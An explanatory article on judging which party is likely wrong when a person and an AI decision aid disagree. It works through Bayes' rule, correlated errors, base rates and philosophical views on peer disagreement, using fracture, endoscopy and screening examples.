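# When a person and an AI aid disagree: working out which one is probably wrong

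## What a disagreement can and cannot tell you

An AI decision aid is a program that answers a question a person also has to answer, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture or whether two aircraft are on course to collide. When the two answers differ, the person has to work out how likely it is that the aid made the mistake, usually when nobody knows the right answer. That likelihood depends on how often each party errs, whether they tend to err on the same cases, and how common the condition is that both are looking for.

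For example, an emergency doctor examines an X-ray of a patient's wrist and writes "no fracture", but an AI aid labels the same image "fracture". Over the last 1,000 wrists, all later checked with a better scan, the aid was right 900 times and the doctor 800 times. This patient has not yet had the better scan.

Those two records give each party's accuracy, which is the share of cases it gets right when it answers on its own. The aid's accuracy (*a*) is 0.9 and the doctor's (*h*) is 0.8. The doctor's accuracy includes only answers recorded before seeing the AI's output, since the output may influence later answers. If the doctor switched to the aid's answer on 50 of the 1,000 wrists, the figure of 800 would still be based on the answers before the switch. The base rate (π) is the share of all cases in which the condition is present. If 300 of the 1,000 wrists had a fracture, the base rate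 is 0.3.

Based on its record, the aid has a 100 in 1,000 chance of being wrong about this wrist before anyone compares the two answers. The question is how the disagreement changes that chance.

### The four possible outcomes

When a person and an AI each answer a yes/no question, there are four possible outcomes: both are right, only the AI is wrong, only the person is wrong, or both are wrong. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) collects counts of these outcomes from seven clinical studies in which clinicians answered first without help and then saw an AI's answer. In one, radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans with the help of a simulated AI. In another, 21 endoscopists used a real AI tool to diagnose colorectal lesions in 504 video clips. These two studies recorded 1,548 and 10,580 pairs of answers, respectively,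 and the table scales each total to 1,000.

| Outcome | Do the answers match? | Knee MRI, per 1,000 | Colorectal endoscopy, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Yes | 619 | 627 |
| Only the AI wrong | No | 144 | 141 |
| Only the human wrong | No | 183 | 102 |
| Both wrong | Yes | 54 | 130 |

In these rows, the knee AI was right in 619 + 183 = 802 cases per 1,000 and the radiologists in 619 + 144 = 763. In the endoscopy study, the humans were right more often than the AI, in 768 cases per 1,000 compared with 729.

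When the doctor and the aid give different answers to a yes/no question, such as whether a wrist is fractured, exactly one of them is wrong. This is the one thing a disagreement establishes for certain, and it holds only when there are just two possible answers. If the doctor had named a break in one bone and the aid a break in another, they could both be wrong, because the wrist might be intact. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) uses the two-answer case for the simplest version of its analysis, in which, if the human is wrong, a model is right exactly when it disagrees with the human.

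Agreement tells you less than disagreement does. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), a study of language models that check one another, points out that when two models agree, they may both be right or share an error. The endoscopists and their tool gave matching answers in 757 cases per 1,000. In 130 of those both were wrong, and nothing in the two answers would have led anyone to look again.

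A disagreement shows that at least one party is wrong, but not which one. A person who knew only that the knee radiologists and the AI had disagreed 327 times per 1,000 could not divide that number into 144 and 183 without knowing the correct answers. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2006) observes that it would be absurd to decide you are better than an advisor simply by noting the cases where you disagreed and supposing that the advisor made most of the mistakes. A doctor does this by counting every disagreement with the aid as the aid's error.

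### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Someone who asks whether the aid is "probably wrong" after a disagreement may have either of two things in mind:

- Has the disagreement raised the AI's probability of error?
- Is the AI now more likely to be wrong than the human?

Answering them requires a posterior, which is the probability of a claim after taking an observation into account. Here the claim is that the AI is wrong, and the observation is that the AI and the person disagree. In the knee study, the AI was wrong in 198 cases per 1,000, or 20%. It was wrong in 144 of the 327 disagreements, so the posterior is 144/327, or 44%. Disagreement more than doubled the AI's probability of error, but the radiologist was still more likely to be wrong. For the endoscopy tool, the probability of error rose from 27% to 58%. The tool was already slightly more likely to be wrong than the endoscopists,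 who erred in 23% of cases, and disagreement widened the gap to 58% against 42%.

Since exactly one party is wrong when they disagree, their probabilities of error add up to one, and the AI is more likely to be wrong whenever its probability of error, given the disagreement, exceeds one half. In the knee study, disagreement raised that probability from 20% to 44%. A radiologist who noticed only the increase might well have overruled the AI, and over many such cases would have made more errors than by accepting its answer.

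Philosophers of science meet the same ambiguity in the word "confirm". Evidence may confirm a hypothesis by making it more probable than it was, or by leaving it more probable than not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Rudolf Carnap's term "firmness" for the second sense, and gives a medical example that separates the two. A patient has an infection of unknown origin, and antibiotics fail. The failure counts against bacteria, so it lends some support to each of several viral diagnoses. But at most one of these diagnoses can be more probable than not, because they exclude one another.

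### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule connects a claim's probability before an observation to its probability afterward. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The knee AI's odds of error before any comparison were 198 to 802, or about 0.25.

The other ingredient is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. When the knee AI was wrong (198 cases per 1,000), the radiologist disagreed with it in 144, or 73%. When it was right (802 cases), the radiologist disagreed in 183, or 23%. Dividing 73% by 23% gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.2. The rule is then a single multiplication:

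odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio

Writing W for "the AI is wrong" and D for "the two disagree", this is

P(W given D) / P(not W given D) = [P(W) / P(not W)] × [P(D given W) / P(D given not W)]

For the knee study, 0.25 × 3.2 comes to about 0.79. That is 144 to 183 again, or 44%.

In this formula, the disagreement has raised the AI's probability of error if the likelihood ratio is above 1, and the AI is more likely wrong than the human if the odds after the observation are above 1. A disagreement was evidence of similar strength in both studies, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.7 in the endoscopy study and 3.2 in the knee study. The verdicts differed mainly because the endoscopy tool started from worse odds, 271 to 729.

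In a yes/no task, the human and the AI disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. The likelihood ratio therefore compares how often the human is right when the AI is wrong with how often the human is wrong when the AI is right. Knowing only that the human is right 80% of the time overall is not enough to work out either rate.

The doctor's first answer, that there is no fracture, came from looking at the X-ray of the wrist, and that answer is already one half of the disagreement. Treating the look as a further reason to think the aid mistaken would count it twice. Elga's rule avoids this. As Wilson reports it in *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*, when you learn that an advisor disagrees, your probability of being right should equal the probability you would have given to being right in such a disagreement before you thought the matter through. Elga also separates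 rating an advisor's judgement from deciding what to do with the advisor's opinion once you have rated it, but he offers no general method for the rating. Bayes' rule does not provide one either, and the accuracies that go into it have to come from cases with known answers.

### Answers that correlate and errors that correlate

Two competent parties will mostly give the same answers, usually because both are often right rather than because they think alike. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how vision models group shapes, calculates that two observers who are each right 95% of the time, and whose errors are independent, still agree on 90.5% of cases. At an accuracy of about 72%, they agree on 60%. Their answers are related because both are responding to the same facts. To find out whether their errors are also related, one has to control for the correct answer.

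The errors of two parties are conditionally independent if, once the true answer is fixed, knowing whether one party erred doesn't help predict whether the other did. Consider an example adapted from Gorbett and colleagues. Suppose 1,000 claims are all false, and one model wrongly accepts 100 of them while a better model wrongly accepts 50. If the errors are independent, the weaker model accepts the better one's 50 errors at its usual rate of 10%, so both models accept 5 of the same false claims. They disagree on the better model's other 45 errors, which gives anyone watching for disagreements a chance to catch them. At the opposite extreme, the models are just as accurate as before, but the weaker one also makes all 50 of the better one's errors. The better model is then right whenever the two disagree on these claims, so a disagreement never exposes one of its mistakes.

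Campagner and colleagues use conditional independence as an idealised baseline and associate it with settings where neither party sees the other's output before answering. Their counts suggest that keeping the parties apart is not enough to make their errors independent. If the errors had been independent, the endoscopists and their tool would both have been wrong about 663 times in 10,580. They were both wrong 1,371 times, even though the endoscopists gave their first answers unaided. In the knee study, where the AI was simulated, there were 83 shared errors, compared with about 73 expected under independence.

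The agreement rates show the same contrast. Given the accuracy of the human and the AI, chance alone would have produced 66% agreement in the knee study and 62% in the endoscopy study. The actual rates were 67% and 76%. Error correlation (ρ) puts both studies on one scale. It is the correlation, across cases, between the AI being wrong and the human being wrong, and it is about 0.04 for the knee study and 0.36 for endoscopy.

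These comparisons are rough. They pool cases with and without the condition, so if both parties find one group harder, their errors will be concentrated in that group even if they are independent within each group. The endoscopy figures also count each clip once for every endoscopist who judged it, so a single hard clip can add many shared errors. Still, a doubling of shared errors is a reason not to assume that two parties' errors are independent just because they worked separately.

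*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) offers a model of how a person's evidence and an AI's can overlap. A worker forms a tentative answer, sees the AI's recommendation and decides whether to revise. The worker and the AI each rely on a set of cues, which are small pieces of information that each point, unreliably, towards one answer. On a mechanics question, these might be the relevant physical principles or patterns remembered from similar problems. If both lean on the standard textbook derivation, they have many of the same cues, and a misleading cue they share will mislead both. If they have separate cues, their evidence is independent given the correct answer.

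The idea long predates current AI. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, examined operators who watched a process alongside an automatic alarm. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, trace the study of such pairs to Pollack and Madans in 1964. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, gave the first detailed analysis, with flight decks and power-plant control rooms among their examples. They modelled the operator and the alarm as monitoring "partially correlated noisy channels", and found that the best threshold for the alarm alone is not the best for the pair. In a later experiment, Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, had people watch for abnormal states with an alarm that used the same information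 as they did, partly the same information or separate information. The more the two sources depended on each other, the worse the pair became at telling abnormal states from normal ones. In the more dependent conditions, which the experimenters thought closer to real life, the alarm was sometimes not worth having.

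## The calculation when the two parties err independently

If the doctor and the aid err independently, their accuracies are enough to work out how often the aid is wrong when they disagree. Out of 1,000 wrists, the aid gets 100 wrong. The doctor gets 80% of those right, as usual, so they disagree on 80 wrists where the aid is wrong. The aid gets the other 900 right, and the doctor gets 180 of those wrong, so they disagree on another 180. In total they disagree on 260 wrists, and the aid is wrong on 80 of them, or 31%.

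The general formula comes from the same count. Only the AI errs in a share h(1 − a) of all cases, and only the human errs in a share a(1 − h). When there are two possible answers, these cases make up all the disagreements, so

P(AI wrong given disagreement) = h(1 − a) / [h(1 − a) + a(1 − h)]

For a = 0.90 and h = 0.80, this is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 0.31. The disagreement raises the aid's probability of error from 0.10 to 0.31 and the doctor's from 0.20 to 0.69. A doctor who overruled the aid every time would be wrong in 180 of the 260 disagreements. When the two agree, the aid's probability of error drops to about 0.03, since they are both right on 720 wrists and both wrong on 20.

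The denominator of the formula is the disagreement rate. Amin and colleagues derive the same expression for cases in which a person feels confident, and work out how it changes with the AI's error rate. When that error rate rises by one percentage point, disagreement rises by 2h − 1 points, which is 0.6 of a point for the doctor. An aid that never erred would cut the disagreements only from 260 to 200, and all 200 would be the doctor's mistakes. If the person were right half the time, a perfect AI and a useless one would each disagree with them on 50% of cases.

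### The odds form

Dividing the AI's share of the disagreements by the human's gives a shorter version:

odds that the AI rather than the human is wrong = [h / (1 − h)] ÷ [a / (1 − a)]

The doctor's odds of being right are 4 to 1 and the aid's are 9 to 1, so the odds that the aid is the one that's wrong are 4 to 9. That is 4 cases in 13, or 31% again.

This calculation applies Bayes' rule. The AI's odds of error before the disagreement were 1 to 9, and the likelihood ratio is h / (1 − h), which is 4. If the two err independently, how strongly a disagreement counts against the AI depends only on the human's accuracy. When a person who is right 90% of the time disagrees, the AI's odds of error are multiplied by 9. For a person who is right 95% of the time, the multiplier is 19, and for someone who guesses at random, the odds don't change. Disagreement from anyone who does better than chance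 makes an AI error more probable, but the AI is more likely than the human to be wrong only if the human is more accurate.

| AI's accuracy | Human's accuracy | AI's probability of error before | AI wrong, given disagreement | Human wrong, given disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

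In the last row, the disagreement makes an AI error about eight times as probable as before, but the human is still the one who is wrong in 11 disagreements out of 12. A person would have to be right in nearly 99% of cases to be 90% confident, from a disagreement alone, that an aid with an accuracy of 0.90 is wrong.

The formula predicts from the accuracies in the knee MRI study described earlier that the AI will be wrong in 44% of disagreements, which matches the actual count. For the endoscopy tool, also described earlier, it predicts 55%, but the actual figure was 58%. The formula doesn't account for shared errors, and the endoscopists and their tool had many. It also assumes that each party is equally accurate on cases with and without the condition, which is true of few doctors or aids.

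### More than two possible answers

Suppose the aid has to choose between four answers: no fracture, or a fracture in one of three named bones. Now the doctor and the aid can disagree and both be wrong. Write K for the number of possible answers, and assume that when either party errs, it is equally likely to land on any of the K − 1 wrong ones. If both err, they then pick the same wrong answer with probability 1/(K − 1) and different ones with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). Adding those cases to the disagreements gives

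P(disagree) = a(1 − h) + h(1 − a) + (1 − a)(1 − h)(K − 2)/(K − 1)

With K = 4 and the doctor's and aid's usual accuracies, the probability of disagreement is 0.18 + 0.08 + 0.013, or about 0.273. Dividing each term by this total shows that the aid is right in 0.66 of disagreements, the doctor in 0.29 and neither in 0.05. The aid is therefore wrong in 0.29 + 0.05 = 0.34 of disagreements, a little more than in the yes/no case.

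| Possible answers | AI's accuracy | Human's accuracy | AI right | Human right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

The number of possible answers does not change which party is more likely to be right. In the first three rows, the odds that the AI is right rather than the human stay at 9 to 4. But on a hard task, such as the one in the bottom row, the AI can be more likely to be right than the human and still be more likely wrong than right. Someone who has to pick one of the two answers should pick the AI's, but someone with time to look again should do so, because in more than a fifth of these disagreements the correct answer is one that neither party gave.

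The calculation assumes that errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers, but real mistakes tend to cluster on a few tempting ones, such as the bone that most often breaks. If both parties put 80% of their errors on the same wrong answer and 10% on each of the other two, they will make the same mistake more often, and the share of disagreements in which neither is right falls from 5% to under 3%. The general formula replaces (K − 2)/(K − 1) with one minus the sum of the squared shares of errors on each wrong answer. When errors are spread evenly, agreement is more reassuring if there are more possible answers, because two independent mistakes are less likely to coincide. The aid's probability of error after an agreement is 2.7% with two answers and 0.9% with four.

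### Misjudging one's own accuracy

The calculation needs the doctor's actual accuracy, which a doctor who has never checked may overestimate. Suppose the doctor believes that h is 0.95 when it is 0.80. The formula then gives the probability that the doctor is right as 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045), or 0.68, instead of 0.31. The doctor concludes that the aid is probably wrong and keeps the first answer, so the final decisions are right 80% of the time. They would have been right 90% of the time if the doctor had accepted the aid's answer.

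In the odds form, the doctor has used 19 instead of 4, so the final odds are 4.75 times too high. This factor is the same whatever the aid's accuracy, but whether the error changes the decision depends on the aid. If the aid were right 99% of the time, the doctor's mistaken belief would raise the apparent probability that it is wrong from 0.04 to 0.16, and the doctor would still accept its answer. If the aid were right 90% of the time, any belief above 0.90 in the doctor's own accuracy would reverse the decision. Small exaggerations also matter more when the true accuracy is high. Overstating 0.95 as 0.99 distorts the odds by a factor of 5.2, slightly more than overstating 0.80 as 0.95.

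The doctor could notice that something is wrong without learning any of the correct answers. If the accuracies really were 0.95 and 0.90, the two would disagree on 140 wrists per 1,000, but they disagree on 260. The doctor cannot tell from this count which accuracy is too high. A doctor who still assumes an accuracy of 0.95 can explain all 260 disagreements by concluding that the aid is right only 77% of the time. The aid would then be wrong in 85% of the disagreements, which would seem to support the doctor's inflated estimate even though the figure was calculated from it.

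Elga argues that rating yourself above an advisor by counting disagreements involves the same circularity. Suppose two friends regard each other as equally good judges of horse races. If one could reasonably be 70% confident of being right each time they differed, then after enough races that friend could be almost certain of being the better judge, even without learning any results. Elga concludes that when they differ, each should put the chance of being right at 50%, and he calls this the equal weight view.

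### Whether one's own reasoning counts

The doctor might object that 80% is only an average, and that the bone in this wrist is plainly intact. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a fair reply. They usually discuss it for epistemic peers, two people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Under Elga's slightly different definition, someone is your peer on a question if you think the two of you are equally likely to be mistaken if you disagree about it. In the yes/no calculation above, that describes two parties with the same accuracy, for whom the formula gives 0.50.

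Elga's rule of using the probability you would have given beforehand also applies when the parties are unequal, and it accounts for what you have since learned about the circumstances of the disagreement. In his example, you know that your friend thinks poorly in hot weather, and beforehand you would have been 80% confident that a disagreement on a hot day was your friend's mistake. If the day turns out hot and you disagree, 80% is the right figure, even if you are equally good on average.

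A doctor can follow this rule by using accuracies from similar cases. Suppose that on X-rays taken through a plaster cast, the aid is right 60% of the time and the doctor 75%. When they disagree, the odds that the aid is wrong are 3 ÷ 1.5, or 2 to 1. For a wrist in a cast, the doctor should therefore use 0.67 as the probability that the aid is wrong, even though the figure for wrists in general is 0.31.

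When two people get different answers to a multiplication, the circumstances Elga would consider include how much coffee each had drunk, how much scratch paper each had and how confident each felt. He would leave out the steps of the calculation, because anyone who weighed those would be redoing the multiplication, and the resulting probability would no longer be independent of the dispute.

*Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen 2007) defends a similar demand with an example about a restaurant bill. Two friends often split bills in their heads, and when their answers have differed, each has been right equally often. Tonight one gets $43 a head and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should now be about equally confident in the two answers. Neither may explain the disagreement by arguing that their own answer is right and so the friend must have made a mistake. Christensen's later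 paper, *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, turns this into a principle called Independence: when I decide how much another person's belief should change mine, I should assess their belief "in a way that doesn't rely on the reasoning behind my initial belief".

Christensen's best argument for this is based on what the parties would have said in advance. Two equally good forecasters are about to study the same weather data. Each would say that, if their forecasts differed, neither of them would be more likely to have erred. Each also knows that they will find their own reasoning convincing. So when they do disagree and each finds their own reasoning convincing, he argues, neither has learned anything that should change that answer.

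In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, Kelly (2006) rejects the idea that the two sides are in the same position. If one peer has weighed the evidence correctly and the other has not, that difference bears directly on whose judgement to credit. He says that treating them as equals regardless assumes the conclusion. The peer who is right doesn't have to claim to be the better judge in general, because equally good judges can differ in how well they judge a particular case, just as equally skilled chess players do not always draw.

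Kelly later softened his position. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010), he imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof and shows it to a series of colleagues, who all independently call it unsound. Their verdicts are evidence of a mistake, so the mathematician should become less sure, but the proof is evidence too. On Kelly's "total evidence view", a reasonable belief depends on both the original evidence and people's opinions about it, and neither always outweighs the other.

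The two positions give different answers in one of Kelly's cases. Two peers study the same evidence, which supports a probability of 0.2 for some hypothesis. One arrives at 0.2 and the other at 0.8. If they split the difference, both end at 0.5, and the result no longer depends on what the evidence supports. Kelly finds it implausible that the person who read the evidence correctly should move as far as the person who misread it. He also describes two people who both misread evidence that supports 0.3, one arriving at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. If they average, both settle on 0.8, and their confidence now looks reasonable simply because they met.

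Christensen replies that responding correctly to a peer's opinion does not repair an earlier mistake. The peer who started at 0.2 can rationally end at 0.5, having handled the evidence properly and then encountered a misleading opinion, while the peer who started at 0.8 also ends at 0.5 but with the original error uncorrected. He adds that a fact about a person's reasoning can matter to that person in a way it matters to nobody else. If you may have taken a drug that ruins your algebra without your noticing, you should doubt your own answer to an algebra problem, but a bystander working on the same problem has no reason to doubt theirs because of your drug.

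Splitting the difference is a rough way to give two opinions equal weight. Christensen notes that if you are 92% confident of something and learn that an equally good judge has independently reached 91%, you should become more confident, whereas splitting the difference would make you slightly less confident. Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?*, found that several obvious ways of stating the view in Bayesian terms are untenable. Wilson objects that Elga's rule can give different results depending on whether you apply it before or after taking other evidence into account. In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2010) concedes that a rule of moving toward the opinions of trusted advisors can give incoherent advice when the rule itself is in dispute, as it is among philosophers, and he makes an exception for that subject.

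Elga and Christensen offer more practical help than Kelly to someone who has to judge many disagreements with an aid. Kelly admits that responding correctly to evidence may feel no different from responding incorrectly. A doctor who gave extra weight to every reading that seemed sound would therefore give it to most of the 180 mistaken readings along with the 80 correct ones. A sign that separates the two groups, such as image quality, would help, and both Elga and Christensen allow a person to use signs like that.

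Kelly's disagreement with them is also narrower when the aid gives a label without reasons. He agrees that if two equally reliable thermometers show different temperatures, their owners should trust both readings equally. He would treat a person's opinion the same way when you don't know the reasons for it. He gives the original evidence extra weight once the two sides have shared their reasons and can examine each other's, which isn't possible when the aid outputs only "fracture".

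### When one answer is absurd

Suppose the friend at the restaurant says each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill. Everyone in this debate agrees that you need not take that answer seriously. But the case looks like a problem for Elga and Christensen, because the natural reason for dismissing $450 is that it can't be right, and that sounds like the reasoning they want to set aside.

Elga discusses a version in which you get $28 and your friend gets $280. He counts your reaction to your friend's $280 as one of the circumstances of the disagreement. Before doing the sum, you would have said that if your friend's answer struck you as insane, your friend would probably be wrong. His explanation depends on your not having similar information about how your answer strikes your friend. If you each find the other's answer insane, and each of you has been wrong in about half of such disputes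 before, the odds are even again.

Christensen looks instead at the kind of reasoning behind each answer. You have compared $450 with the total on the bill, a check that goes wrong far less often than mental arithmetic, and your friend has probably skipped it. If your own sum had come to $450, the same check would have made you reject it. He adds a lottery example to show that strong confidence is not enough by itself. A friend holds one of a million tickets, each printed with three numbers that the holder must add to get the entry number. You add them and find that the ticket has lost, as you were almost certain it would. Your friend adds them and announces a win. Your confidence should now fall sharply, because you are both relying on mental addition and you have no reason to trust yours more.

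Kelly's account needs no special explanation for this case. The total on the bill is such strong evidence that each share is less than $450 that a peer's opinion hardly counts against it. All three accounts imply the same answer, so the example doesn't settle which of them is right. Elga's is the easiest to apply to an aid, because a hospital could review the outputs its doctors had found absurd and count how many were correct.

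The case is harder when neither answer is absurd. Suppose you work out the $43 on paper, check it several times with a calculator, and have no doubt about it. Your friend appears to do the same but says the answer is $45. If you were equally accurate, the formula would give a 0.50 probability that you are right, however high that accuracy was, yet many people feel that you should barely lower your confidence. Christensen shares that intuition and thinks it is compatible with Independence. Two people who have checked their sums so thoroughly will almost never honestly reach different answers, so when they seem to, something odd has probably happened. Your friend may be joking, lying or drunk, and you can rule out those explanations more easily for yourself than for your friend.

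Suppose that, after such careful checking, each of you would get a sum wrong once in a million times, and that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance your friend is joking. In a million dinners, about 102 would end with different answers: one because of your mistake, one because of your friend's, and 100 because of jokes. You would be wrong in about 1% of those disagreements. Your accuracies were never equal, because your friend's has to account for every answer they announce, including jokes. An aid's accuracy likewise has to account for everything that can go wrong before its answer reaches the doctor, including a mislabelled file or another patient's X-ray.

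## How the base rate and the direction of the disagreement change the answer

To allow for a doctor or an aid that is better at recognising intact wrists than broken ones, or the reverse, the calculation needs two figures for each party instead of a single accuracy. Sensitivity (*s*) is the share of present cases a party calls present, and specificity (*t*) is the share of absent cases it calls absent. Accuracy combines them according to the base rate, as *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* sets out:

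accuracy = sπ + t(1 − π)

When the condition is rare, accuracy is close to specificity and hardly depends on sensitivity. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition to detect early neoplasia (cancerous or precancerous growth) in images of the esophagus. One team's program was right on 97% of its validation images but missed a third of the neoplasia. A program that called every image normal would have been right on about 95%.

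A party's accuracy can change with the base rate even when its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose an aid has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.93, and a doctor has 0.80 and 0.95. In an emergency department where 30% of wrists have a fracture, the aid is right 92% of the time and the doctor 91%. Among patients X-rayed for arthritis, of whom 1% have a fracture, the aid is right 93% of the time and the doctor 95%. The doctor is now more accurate, so by the earlier formula the aid is more likely to be wrong when they disagree. But that formula averages over two very different kinds of disagreement, those where only the aid reports a fracture and those where only the doctor does.

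### One formula for each direction

Suppose the AI says yes and the human says no. The AI is wrong if the condition is absent, the AI gives a false alarm and the human correctly says no. The human is wrong if the condition is present, the AI finds it and the human misses it. If the two err independently among present cases, and also among absent ones, the probability of each combination is a simple product. Writing A for the AI and H for the human,

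P(AI wrong, given AI yes and human no) = (1 − π)(1 − t_A)t_H / [(1 − π)(1 − t_A)t_H + π s_A(1 − s_H)]

If the human says yes and the AI says no, the AI is wrong when the condition is present:

P(AI wrong, given human yes and AI no) = π s_H(1 − s_A) / [π s_H(1 − s_A) + (1 − π)(1 − t_H)t_A]

Among 10,000 of the arthritis patients, 100 would have a fracture and 9,900 would not. The aid would wrongly flag a fracture in 693 of the intact wrists, and the doctor would correctly reject 658 of those. The aid would also flag 90 of the real fractures, of which the doctor would miss 18. So when the aid flags a fracture and the doctor does not, the aid is wrong in 658 of 676 cases, or 97%. The same calculation for the opposite disagreement, and for the emergency department, gives the rest of the table.

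| Base rate | Who says "fracture" | Fracture present, per 10,000 | Fracture absent, per 10,000 | Probability that the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Only the AI | 18 | 658 | 0.97 |
| 1% | Only the doctor | 8 | 460 | 0.02 |
| 30% | Only the AI | 540 | 466 | 0.46 |
| 30% | Only the doctor | 240 | 326 | 0.42 |

For the arthritis patients, the formula based on accuracy alone gives 0.58. That is correct as an average over all disagreements about these patients, but badly wrong for any particular one, because the answer depends on who said "fracture", which the doctor always knows.

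### Why a lone alarm is usually false

The 0.97 comes from Bayes' rule in odds form. The aid reports a fracture for 90% of broken wrists and 7% of intact ones, so a positive report multiplies the odds of a fracture by about 12.9. The doctor reports no fracture for 20% of broken wrists and 95% of intact ones, so that answer multiplies the odds by 0.21. Together, the two answers multiply the odds by only 2.7. When the doctor reports a fracture and the aid doesn't, the combined multiplier is 1.7. In both cases the answers largely cancel, so the probability of a fracture stays close to the base rate. Among the arthritis patients, it rises from 1% to 2.7% if only the aid reports a fracture and to 1.7% if only the doctor does.

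When a condition is rare and only the AI or only the human flags a case, that flag is usually wrong. Ignoring it can still be unsafe. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second reader missed 45 cancers, including 13 that the AI had flagged and the reader had dismissed.

When the aid reports a fracture and the doctor disagrees, the aid is probably wrong, mainly because most of its alarms are false to begin with. Among the arthritis patients, 693 of the aid's 783 alarms (89%) are false. Among the alarms the doctor disagrees with, 97% are false. When the aid reports no fracture, it is wrong about once in 1,000 times. A "yes" from the doctor makes it about 16 times as likely that the aid is wrong, but the aid is still wrong in only 2% of these disagreements.

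At higher base rates, a lone alarm is more often right. With this aid and this doctor, the aid's lone alarm is more likely true than false once the base rate passes 27%, and the doctor's once it passes 37%. Between those two points, the aid is more likely to be right whichever way they disagree, which is why both figures for the emergency department are below one half. Below 27%, whichever of them did not raise the alarm is more likely to be right, and above 37%, whichever of them did. Someone who always sided with the more accurate of the two would get many of these disagreements wrong.

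Even when the aid and the doctor agree that a patient has a condition, they are more likely to be wrong if the condition is rare. Among the 10,000 arthritis patients, both report a fracture in 72 wrists that have one and 35 that don't, so about a third of the fractures they agree on are false alarms.

The same arithmetic applies outside medicine. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) examines programs that detect AI-generated images. If 1% of images were synthetic, only 13% of the alerts from a combination of several detectors would be correct, compared with 57% for one detector used alone. The combination wrongly flags genuine images 9.4 times as often. At a low base rate, a small difference in specificity can matter more than a large difference in sensitivity.

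### Carrying figures over from an enriched sample

Researchers often test aids on samples with a far higher share of positive cases than ordinary practice. If only 1% of patients had the condition, a sample with 500 positive cases would need about 50,000 patients. According to Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, studies submitted for regulatory approval commonly use samples in which about half the cases have the disease, mainly to keep the samples manageable. They discuss a program for detecting blood clots in the lungs that is approved in both the United States and Europe. Its sensitivity is 94% and its specificity 95%. In a hospital where 3% of patients have such a clot, its accuracy is 95%, but 63% of its alarms are false. In a sample where half the patients had a clot, only about 5% of its alarms would be false.

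A hospital can make the same mistake with disagreements. Suppose it tests the wrist aid and the doctor on 1,000 X-rays, half of which show a fracture. In 123 cases the aid says "fracture" and the doctor doesn't, and the aid is right in 90 of them. The hospital might conclude that the aid is right about three times in four in disagreements like these. Among the arthritis patients, it would be right less than 3% of the time, even though the aid and the doctor read X-rays as well as before.

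The hospital should carry over the sensitivities and specificities and put the local base rate into the formulas. It can also correct the odds directly. Moving from a base rate of 50% to one of 1% multiplies the odds that a lone alarm is false by 99. Those odds were 33 to 90, or 0.37, in the test sample, so they are about 37 to 1 among the arthritis patients, which corresponds to the 97% in the table.

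Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured how large this mistake can be. Their detector scanned the price of stock-index futures for sudden moves, which it took as signs of an official economic announcement, and the researchers could check its output against official records. They ran it on three sets of dates:

- Federal Reserve meeting dates, all of which had an announcement. Every date the detector flagged was correct.
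- The first Friday of each month, when 82% of dates had a US jobs report. It was right on 91% of the dates it flagged.
- Business days 6 to 16 of each month, when about 10% of dates had an inflation report. It was right on 18%.

Someone who averaged the first two results would have expected 95.5% of the flags in the third set to be correct. Bayes' rule with the local base rate predicted 17.7%, close to the measured 18.3%. The Federal Reserve dates could not have revealed the problem, because every case there was positive and the detector had no chance to raise a false alarm. On dates without an announcement, its false-positive rate was about 36%.

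The esophagus competition shows the same drop for a medical AI. Neoplasia appeared in about 12% of the test images. When the organisers set the winning program to catch 90% of it, 32% of its alarms were correct. They then resampled the images to a ratio they considered realistic for routine check-ups, with 100 normal images for each one showing neoplasia, and the share of correct alarms fell to 3.5%. The 32% result implies that the program flagged about 27% of normal images. With that rate, Bayes' rule predicts that 3.3% of alarms in the resampled set would be correct, so the change in base rate explains nearly all of the drop.

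A hospital can sometimes avoid the problem without a huge representative sample. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* compared a set of mammograms enriched with cancers with a full screening cohort. The two gave statistically similar results after the researchers weighted the healthy cases to restore a realistic ratio to cancers. They add that the data must be carefully collected, because weighting cannot supply kinds of cases that the sample left out.

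### When sensitivity and specificity change too

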